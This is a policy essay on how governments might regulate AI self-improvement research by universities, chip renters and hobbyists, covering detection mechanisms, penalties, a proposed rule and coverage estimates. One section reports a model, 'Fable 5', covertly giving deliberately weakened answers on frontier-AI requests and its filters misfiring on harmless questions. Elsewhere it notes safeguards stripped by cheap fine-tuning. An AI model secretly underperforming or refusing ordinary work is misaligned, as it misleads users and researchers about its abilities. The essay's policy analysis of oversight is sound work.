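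Computing use has also been rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, Barnett found that total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole rise. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That much computing would take eight chips nearly ten years and 1,000 chips about a month.

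The effect of limiting computing depends heavily on whether new ideas need that much of it or researchers use it because they have it. If new ideas need it, small groups will contribute less over time, and controls on large clusters will cover most of the important work. If researchers are using what is available, a limit would mostly encourage them to use computing more efficiently. Barnett raises the second possibility and suggests interviewing researchers about their unpublished experiments. A more direct test would be to give several groups small budgets and see how many of the 36 innovations they could rediscover, though it would be hard to find capable researchers who didn't already know them.

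My best guess is that small groups can still find useful methods but can't reliably tell which will matter for the largest models. If so, a rule on rented computing would be more useful for catching the work of testing methods at scale than the work of finding them. Scher warns, though, that a cluster of eight H100s is small enough to be "effectively undetectable", and he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

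### From training models to running them

All of this assumes that people do the research and use computing to test their ideas, but AI agents could do more of the research themselves. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but according to *The Closing Window*, a few are enough to run it. If a company released the weights of a model that was good at AI research, a small group could download it and use it without repeating the training run.

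The group could then have the model read papers, suggest new methods, write the code and analyse the results. The group could run several copies at once if it had the hardware. None of these steps requires training a large model, so a limit on training runs wouldn't apply to them. Fu and colleagues' agent already works this way on a small scale.

But an agent that has a hundred ideas for training a better model still has to find out which ones work. If large experiments are the bottleneck, more ideas won't help much, and the people running the agent will need a large cluster. Scher says that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing power limits research at the leading companies, and that researchers who have studied the question disagree. The answer probably depends on the kind of research. An agent can test a change to its own tools by running itself on programming exercises,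 but a new pretraining method may need a much larger test.

For now, the best evidence about what small groups can do concerns agents that improve the software around a model. Liu and colleagues' results show that an open-weight model can be good enough for this work, but not that it could invent an architecture as important as the transformer.

If open-weight agents did become good researchers, officials would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. Barnett thinks this could mean controlling even small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult. Scher lists possible tools, including chips that run only approved models. He also notes that watching AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. That is true in a monitored data centre, but officials could hardly watch an agent on a home computer without also watching its owner.

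### What remains when an experiment stops

When officials stop a biology experiment, they can look for physical material that can be locked up or destroyed, such as tubes in a freezer, animals in cages or a culture in an incubator. In the rat insulin case of 1977, the remedy included destroying the bacteria.

Physical control isn't perfect, even in biology. Bacteria copy themselves, so a researcher could keep a second tube in another building. If the sequence is in a published paper, somebody else could also try to remake the organism. But they would need materials, equipment and skill, and each of those gives officials another chance to notice.

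Code and weights can be copied without any of this. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and the code of a self-improving agent is far smaller. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and copying removes nothing from the source. An owner who wants to comply can delete the files in front of an inspector but can't prove that no other copy exists.

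*The Closing Window* explains why it is difficult to verify that a model's weights have been deleted, even when a company keeps careful records. Training a large model normally puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save more copies during training. Somebody might also have taken a copy before monitoring began. Barnett therefore calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If only a few people have a copy, officials may be able to stop it from spreading, but they would still struggle to confirm that they had found everyone who had one.

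An order to stop AI self-improvement work can therefore prevent a known person from continuing openly, and a cloud provider or model developer can make continuing more expensive. Neither can restore the situation that existed before the experiment. Inspections and whistleblowers might reveal a hidden copy, but finding nothing on one computer would prove very little.

Biology has the same difficulty with its software. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Nobody can take those tools back, but DNA screening can still catch some of what people try to build with them.

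## Finding out who breaks the rule, and responding

Searching one computer proves little, so officials would need other ways to detect violations of a rule on AI research. Scher lists 28 possible ways in his June 2026 paper. He leaves open which research would be illegal and asks how a government could tell whether people had stopped doing it.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

The catalogue has four groups:

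- eight mechanisms for finding secret projects, including whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations
- twelve for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, including resident auditors and reviews of code, plans and papers
- five for checking what known AI chips are doing
- three for stopping dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading

Scher admits that five of the 28, such as training researchers in the rules, do not verify anything. They only make violations less likely.

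He has three kinds of violator in mind. The first is a government with a secret data centre, and the second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is good at AI and usually obeys the law. The third is "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers", who may act out of ideology. He expects them to make progress slowly, or through a completely new approach to AI, if at all.

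Much of the catalogue suits companies better than academics and hobbyists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would similarly place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A large university could perhaps host an auditor, but nobody can station one in every hobbyist's home.

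Six mechanisms could plausibly affect a university group or a person at home.

| Mechanism | What it would observe | What it would miss | Cost in privacy | Use in other fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblowers | Projects that colleagues or suppliers know about | People who work alone and tell nobody | Low | Securities fraud |
| Monitoring published research | Papers, public code and events | Anything people keep to themselves | Low | Nuclear safeguards |
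| Review before publication | Papers that authors submit | Unsubmitted papers and unpublished experiments | Moderate, with a high cost to free speech | Nuclear secrets and some patents |
| Interviews | What known researchers will say | Strangers and good liars | High | Chemical weapons inspections |
| Search warrants | Notes, code and logs | People nobody suspects, and hidden copies | Very high, for a few people | Ordinary police work |
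| Automated code review | Code in the organisations or accounts it covers | Code on private machines, and disguised code | High for private code | Finding bugs, but not enforcing research bans |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects. His model for whistleblowing is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But it pays only when the penalties exceed $1 million, and a hobbyist's fine would rarely be large enough to fund a worthwhile reward. Legal protection is also designed for workplaces. A Senate bill, S. 1792, would stop employers from retaliating against current and former employees and contractors, according to Congress Docket, but it might not help a student who reports her supervisor. The draft treaty would protect a wider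 range of people, including suppliers and informants' relatives, and would offer informants asylum.

Reading public papers and code would catch people who continue openly, perhaps on principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency already analyses scientific literature in this way. But a ban on publishing would remove much of this evidence, because people who carried on would stop posting their results.

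Interviews depend on knowing whom to ask, and Barnett points out that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Scher suggests adding lie detector tests, which the CIA and NSA require their staff to take, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Search warrants are more useful because researchers tend to write down what they try. But police need grounds for a search, so they must first identify a suspect some other way.

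Automated code review could cover a whole computer science department cheaply, but it would raise many false alarms. Suppose software checks 10,000 university projects, of which ten break the rule. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, investigators will have nine real cases and about 100 false ones. Scher adds that inspectors would have to make sure the software had checked all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it.

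Some of the other mechanisms exist only as research or proposals. Nobody has a dependable way to prove to outsiders which data trained a model, or to make chips run only approved models. The closest precedent Scher gives for such chips is digital rights management, software meant to stop people from playing copied films and music. He says it has "a poor track record".

### How many people officials would have to watch

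Estimates range from thousands to tens of millions of people, and Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. The group that matters most may be much smaller. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a huge computing budget. At the other extreme, about 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, and the world has roughly 47 million professional software developers.

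An inspector who held two interviews every working day would complete about 440 a year. An estimated 30,000 people could advance the most capable models, and interviewing them all annually would take 68 inspectors, the staff of a small government office. A rule covering any agent that rewrites its own code would apply to many more people. Interviewing 10 million a year, for example, would take nearly 23,000 inspectors.

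### Would a ban stop nine-tenths of the work?

Scher expects criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment to cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law.

He cites criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research, which supports only part of the argument. Nagin found much stronger evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Someone running an agent at home is unlikely to get caught, so a very long sentence may not deter her much more than a short one.

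Laws against things that people can do at home have mostly had smaller effects. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that Prohibition initially cut American alcohol consumption to about 30% of its earlier level, but that consumption recovered to 60–70% within several years. In April 2009 a Swedish law made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared files illegally. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% in the first six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak.

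Neither case closely matches AI research. German community labs, which have premises and named organisers, mostly avoid genetic modification because of the law. University groups would probably respond similarly to a ban, since it would take away the publications, grants and students they want. Hobbyists might behave more like Swedish file sharers.

Scher's estimate could also be right about the total without showing whether hobbyists would comply. If companies did 95% of the work and all of them stopped, total effort would fall to 5% of its previous level even if everybody else ignored the law. Most academics would probably stop, and so would many hobbyists at first, but some of those hobbyists would probably start again once they saw that nobody was getting caught.

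### Starting with a warning

The draft treaty calls for penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation", though its commentary says they may need to be severe. Recent proposals in Congress specify severe penalties.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 and still in committee in November, would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says these could apply to "unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly, as well as to company decision-makers. The bill would also pause work on advanced systems until a new federal department was ready. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, and the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup>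 operations. The largest version of Llama 3 exceeds that, so fine-tuning it at home might be illegal. The 20-year maximum applies only to certain provisions, and the ban on fine-tuning may not be one of them.

The permanent ban would be even harder for an amateur to interpret. Sanders and Casar describe it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as including systems that someone can "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A hobbyist has no good way to tell whether a model meets that description.

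Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the work. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would penalise employees who disable safeguards and people who *knowingly* deploy an unauthorised system. The word "knowingly" would probably give an amateur who made an honest mistake a better defence than a law against recklessness would. However, the bill mainly targets large laboratories.

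A graduated system would keep prosecution for the worst cases:

1. **Warning.** An official explains the rule and asks the person to stop or apply for permission. This suits a first, unintentional violation, much like the notices that volunteer monitors send to radio amateurs.
2. **Loss of access or funds.** A funder suspends a grant, or a company closes an account for rented chips or a hosted model. This works mainly against university groups.
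3. **Civil penalty.** A regulator seeks a fine from someone who ignored the warning, at an amount suited to an individual.
4. **Prosecution.** Prosecutors charge people who knowingly did dangerous work, hid it or carried on after earlier penalties.

Officials could skip the early steps for someone who was deliberately hiding a dangerous project. For everyone else, a warning takes little effort and makes later enforcement easier, because a person who continues after receiving one can't claim ignorance.

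Starting with prosecution would also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. Under the draft treaty, each country would set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries of restricted methods. Suppose a student's agent unexpectedly finds a much cheaper way to train models. If reporting it exposes her to prosecution, and there is only a 1% chance that anyone will otherwise find out, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. A longer sentence makes that reason stronger. If prompt reporting leads to a warning at worst, and officials can still punish concealment heavily, keeping quiet becomes the riskier choice.

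In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will then normally waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA, rather than the FAA, has run the system since 1976, partly because pilots might not confess to the agency that could punish them. In biology, one of the early violations of the recombinant DNA rules became public because the researcher acknowledged it.

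An AI scheme would need similar exclusions, or people could run a banned experiment on purpose and then report it to avoid punishment. It would also achieve less than the aviation scheme if the method had spread before the report.

Governments can also pay people to stay within the rules. Since 1994 the International Science and Technology Center has funded peaceful work by former Soviet weapons scientists, to give them less reason to sell their skills. Grants for permitted research could likewise give academics whose specialty became illegal less reason to break the rules. Such grants would matter less to hobbyists, who don't depend on the work for a living.

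### Monitoring researchers or monitoring their agents

Most of the people officials interviewed or monitored would have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could damage research that the rule was supposed to allow.

American law limits some of this. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment protects academic AI research, and that classifying such research as secret would be a prior restraint. To defend the classification, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher consider classification a sound policy, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal difficulty. The government might meet the test for a method that led directly to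 an uncontrollable system, but it would be very unlikely to meet it for an agent that had become somewhat better at programming exercises.

Scher replies that monitoring AI systems is less objectionable than monitoring people. This view has some legal support, since Mark and Scher do not expect courts to give an AI system free speech rights of its own. Companies already use automated classifiers to look for prohibited requests to their hosted models. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covered everything would be much harder.

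If AI agents did most of the research, there would be less need to question people, but monitoring the agents would still mean monitoring people. A research agent's log contains its owner's instructions, code and unpublished ideas, so reading it is much like reading her notebook. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text people create with AI. A customer may accept a company's checks for misuse without agreeing to let the government see the results. Those checks also don't cover a model running on the customer's own computer.

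The privacy objection is strongest against compulsory interviews and searches without suspicion, and much weaker against reading publicly posted code. It is also weaker when a university agrees to reviews in return for public money, as universities have done with recombinant DNA since the 1970s. A hobbyist has made no such agreement, so officials would usually need specific grounds for suspicion before they could look at her files.

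## Combining the levers: a worked design for AI self-improvement research

How far a rule reaches depends mostly on what a person needs from somebody else. Consider four people who might do AI self-improvement work under an American rule:

- A doctoral student at an American university has a federal grant and wants an agent to search for cheaper training methods.
- An independent researcher in the United States has no grant and rents eight H100s for a weekend to run a fine-tuning loop.
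- A hobbyist in Ohio has a downloaded model edit a training script overnight on her gaming card.
- A university group abroad does the same work as the student, with its own government's money.

### Which levers reach them

| Lever | Student | Renter | Hobbyist | Group abroad | Cost to harmless work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant condition | Yes, through her university | No | No | Only with an American grant | Paperwork and waiting |
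| Statute | Yes | Yes | On paper | Only if its own government passes one | Legal risk where the wording is vague |
| Norms | Fairly well, through supervisors and reviewers | Weakly | Weakly | Fairly well, at shared conferences | Very little |
| Licence | Adds little | Yes, if the cloud provider asks for it | No, it gives her nothing she lacks | Only at American suppliers | A fee and a test |
| Publication rule | Yes, but probably unconstitutional | The same, if he publishes | Only if she shares her code | No | Lost credit and lost debate |
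| Supplier check | If she rents chips or uses a hosted model | Yes | No | Only at American suppliers | False alarms and less privacy |

The grant condition suits the student best. It applies before she has anything to publish, so a publication rule would add little except a constitutional dispute. She could avoid the condition by running the agent at home on her own account, so it should cover students as well as employees, wherever they work. She could also avoid it by seeking private funding or taking a job at a company.

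The independent researcher depends on a cloud provider, which can track how many chips he rents and for how long. The provider could require a registration number before renting him more than a set amount of computing. He would have to fill out a form and give up some privacy. He could avoid this by splitting the job between two providers, renting abroad, or running a smaller experiment for longer on his own hardware.

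No lever reaches the hobbyist without unacceptable drawbacks. A statute would make her work illegal, but nobody would notice the work unless officials searched homes. The software she copies may do more than a statute to limit what she does. Autoresearch doesn't let its agent change the data or the scoring code, and a hobbyist who never thinks about safety will keep that limit unless she deliberately removes it.

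The group abroad could lose access to American models and switch to one with open weights, as Liu and colleagues did. Refusing people by nationality would also hurt American universities. The Computing Research Association, which surveys North American computing departments, counted 29,071 international applications to doctoral programmes in 2025 and 6,419 domestic ones.

### A supplier check in practice

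Anthropic tried a supplier check on AI research in June 2026. According to the documentation for Fable 5, the model would, without telling the user, give deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Willison (2026), a programmer who criticised the policy on his blog, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the policy would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

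Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company apologised the next day and promised to make the limits visible. It would now openly send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The small share of traffic is a poor measure of how much the limits hinder researchers, because a university's machine-learning group could easily be among the 0.1%. Hidden limits are especially bad for science because someone comparing several models would record Fable 5's weakened answers as its real ability. Visible limits avoid this, but they also let a determined user see which requests to reword.

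Fable 5's other filters made mistakes too. The Understanding AI article reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model. The checks also require Anthropic to keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days, or two years if it flags a violation, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted the model internally for this reason. As with the export order later that month, a student who lost Fable 5 could have continued with Opus 4.8.

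### A modest rule

The following rule applies to universities through grant conditions and to people who rent chips through a statute with a supplier check. It does not cover home computers, because few hobbyists would send a notice and most who did would be harmless.

The scope uses a distinction from Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). They separate "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the test or the improvement process. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, usually with people checking the results. Someone filling in a form can easily say whether an agent can edit its own test.

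1. **Scope.** The rule covers automated loops that change a general-purpose model's parameters, its training method, or the test that decides which changes to keep, unless a person approves each change. Most need only a notice. A loop needs approval if it can edit its own test or will use more than 700 H100-hours, which is roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Agents that only rewrite the software around a frozen model are exempt, provided they can't edit the test.
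2. **Safety research.** People who measure or reduce risks can start as soon as they have given notice, even if their project would otherwise need approval. The notice names the score that the loop is trying to improve. Replacing a safety score with an ability score ends the exemption.
3. **Review.** A university committee with machine-learning expertise and at least two outside members reviews its own researchers' projects. A federal office reviews everyone else's. If either takes more than 30 days, the project can start. Cloud providers ask for the notice or approval number but don't read customers' files.
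4. **Reporting.** Researchers report accidents and unexpectedly large improvements within ten days to a body that has no power to punish them. A prompt report of an honest mistake leads to a warning at worst.
5. **Penalties.** Officials start with a warning, then suspend the grant or rental account, then seek a fine. They prosecute only people who knowingly conceal dangerous work.
6. **Review date.** The rule lapses after two years unless the government renews it and publishes its reasons. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen ninefold by then, so the 700-hour limit will need changing anyway.
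7. **Loosening.** A type of project becomes exempt if 300 completed examples have produced no serious accident and no method that greatly cuts the cost of training large models.

Because frozen models are exempt, the rules don't cover Fu and colleagues' agent or most of the other university systems. This is a gap, because such an agent may become better at AI research. But rules that covered these agents would also cover a great deal of ordinary programming, and no one has shown that these gains make an agent dangerous.

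Safety projects that skip approval still need some precautions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating self-improvement research as a special case. The research would be confined to sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and AI systems could not acquire computing power by themselves. A small safety group could meet both conditions fairly cheaply.

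The figure is 300 because, if 1% of projects of some type were dangerous, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be decent evidence that the true rate was below 1%, assuming people reported honestly and future projects resembled past ones. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how bad the worst result could be.

This test would require someone to try a sample of the methods on large models, and the results would show everyone which ones are worth using. The federal office would therefore have to run the trials in a closed facility and keep the successful methods secret for a while, which would probably upset the researchers who found them.

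Scher and colleagues suggest much stricter conditions for ending the halt in their draft treaty, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored AI project. Those conditions might suit a ban on superintelligence but would be far too strict for a student's training experiment, since a rule that stayed in force until they were met could last for decades.

### How many people the rule would cover

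The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports 2,982 new doctoral students in departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, about 15,000 students would enter over five years. Inside Higher Ed reports that 28% of North American computing doctorates in an earlier year were in AI or machine learning, and the same share of 15,000 is about 4,200 students. If a fifth of them do work that the rule covers, it would apply to 840 students, or about 1,000 people including supervisors and postdoctoral researchers.

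The paper counts give a rough check. Chen and colleagues found about 500 self-improvement papers from the second quarter of 2026, or about 2,000 a year. At four authors per paper and two papers per author, that is about 4,000 people. If a quarter of them work at American universities, that again gives 1,000. The other 3,000 can stand in for university researchers abroad, though some of them work for companies. The survey is a sample and includes work that the rule would exempt, so the agreement may be partly luck.

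If a fifth of autoresearch's 9,600 copies led to an American running it at home, there would be about 2,000 hobbyists. The number of independent renters is a pure guess. "Reached" means that a university, provider or official would know about the project, whether or not the researcher would obey the rules.

| Group | People | Assumed share reached | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American academics | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
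| American independents who rent chips | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| American hobbyists at home | 2,000 | 5% (those who also rent chips or belong to a university) | 100 |
| University researchers abroad | 3,000 | 5% (those with American grants or suppliers) | 150 |
| Total | 6,500 | 22% | 1,450 |

Within the United States, the rule would reach 1,300 of 3,500 people, or 37%. The number of hobbyists is the least certain figure, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column counts each academic or renter as doing ten times as much useful work as a hobbyist, which is another guess.

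| American hobbyists | People reached, US only | People reached, with academics abroad | Work reached, US only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 61% | 28% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 22% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 10% | 10% | 37% |

The share of people is low in every row, which matters if any single person could make a dangerous discovery. For concerns about the overall speed of progress, the relevant measure is the share of work, which foreign universities affect more than hobbyists do. If academics abroad each do as much work as American ones, including them in the middle row reduces the share of work from 71% to 29%.

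### Early signs of failure

| Sign | What to check | Other possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers relabel work to escape the definition | Code from a random sample of unregistered university projects | The field changes its vocabulary often |
| Researchers move abroad or to private funders | Where registered researchers work a year later, and who pays them | Better salaries |
| Committees approve everything | Whether they catch planted applications that ought to fail | Most applications are harmless |
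| Incident reports fall | Reports per registered project, compared with a confidential survey | The work has become safer |
| Harmless researchers leave | New safety projects, and the reasons people give for leaving | Enrolment was already falling |

Researchers could easily relabel their work. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers already use "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" loosely for different things. A fall in the number of papers about self-improvement therefore wouldn't prove that researchers were doing less of it, and inspectors would have to read the code to find out.

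The government also needs to collect baseline figures before the rule starts. New doctoral enrolment in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. A similar fall in the rule's first year might have another cause, but critics would blame the rule.

### Should anyone restrict this work?

Scher and colleagues mainly argue that better algorithms would undermine limits on computing. They also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need far less computing. In that case, a small group could matter a great deal, and limits on chips would give little protection.

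Barnett also considers reversibility, and rates continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Governments can repeal an unnecessary rule but can't make people forget a training method, which is a good reason to act before the danger is certain. This doesn't show how much the academic and hobbyist share of progress matters, however, and some harms of a rule are also hard to reverse, since a researcher who leaves the field may not come back.

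Opponents say that small projects aren't dangerous. The blogger akiranin, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, points out that projects like autoresearch use the best available model to improve "a toy version of itself, at best". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the major American laboratories will automate AI research, and that their effective workforces will grow to hundreds of thousands as AI systems take over the work. If that forecast is right, a few thousand outsiders would hardly affect the pace.

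Scher could reply with Barnett's finding that many innovations needed only a few chips, but small experiments often don't show which methods will work at scale. The two sides could test this by tracking how many methods from small groups end up in large models. Until someone does, the evidence supports asking for notice much more strongly than it supports a ban.

A restriction could also damage safety research. When Anthropic limited Fable 5, critics feared that academics would no longer be able to test the model or do AI research in the public interest. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Anthropic defended the limits by saying they avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. The draft treaty's exception for specific applications doesn't help someone who studies how general-purpose models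 fail. A safety exemption would help, but it would let some people disguise ordinary research as safety work.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everybody else. In a thread that Willison reproduces, he proposed the reverse, that everyone except the leading laboratory could use its top model for such research. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", which is wrong because the second-best laboratory could use the model to overtake the leader. His proposal would still spread power more evenly, which is his main concern. He would rather "open it up and democratize it" than slow self-improvement.

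Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is the greater threat, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a fair answer to critics of their treaty, which would stop the large companies as well. But it would not justify a rule that restrained universities while the companies carried on, so the modest rule above is hard to justify unless the companies face limits at least as strict.

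### Restricting only large developers and dangerous weights

A government could leave academics and hobbyists alone and regulate only large developers and the release of dangerous weights. It would have far fewer organisations to oversee, all with offices, lawyers and large data centres. Barnett prefers to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

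This approach would also limit the hobbyist in Ohio without anyone monitoring her. Her agent's abilities depend largely on the best model she can download. If companies withheld models capable of automating AI research, she would have to work with weaker ones.

Besides pushing people towards unmonitored copies, restricting open weights would hurt countries that can't train their own models, as Gomes points out. He cites a count showing that only 39 countries have public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. American researchers would also lose out, because they need strong open models to study how such models work. Banning the release of only the most dangerous models would do less harm to both groups, but Chinese developers could still publish theirs unless Beijing agreed to a similar rule.

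A release rule should also require officials to test a downloadable model with its safeguards already removed, because people can remove them so easily. Gomes describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a closed model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, also broke its safeguards. The model's owner sold fine-tuning as a service, so officials should test models offered this way with their safeguards removed too.

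The main case this approach misses is a university group finding a much cheaper training method on small models and publishing it. With a notice requirement, the government would at least know that the group was looking for one. If the method worked, a rule for large developers could limit its use in the biggest training runs, but smaller groups could use it as soon as they read the paper.
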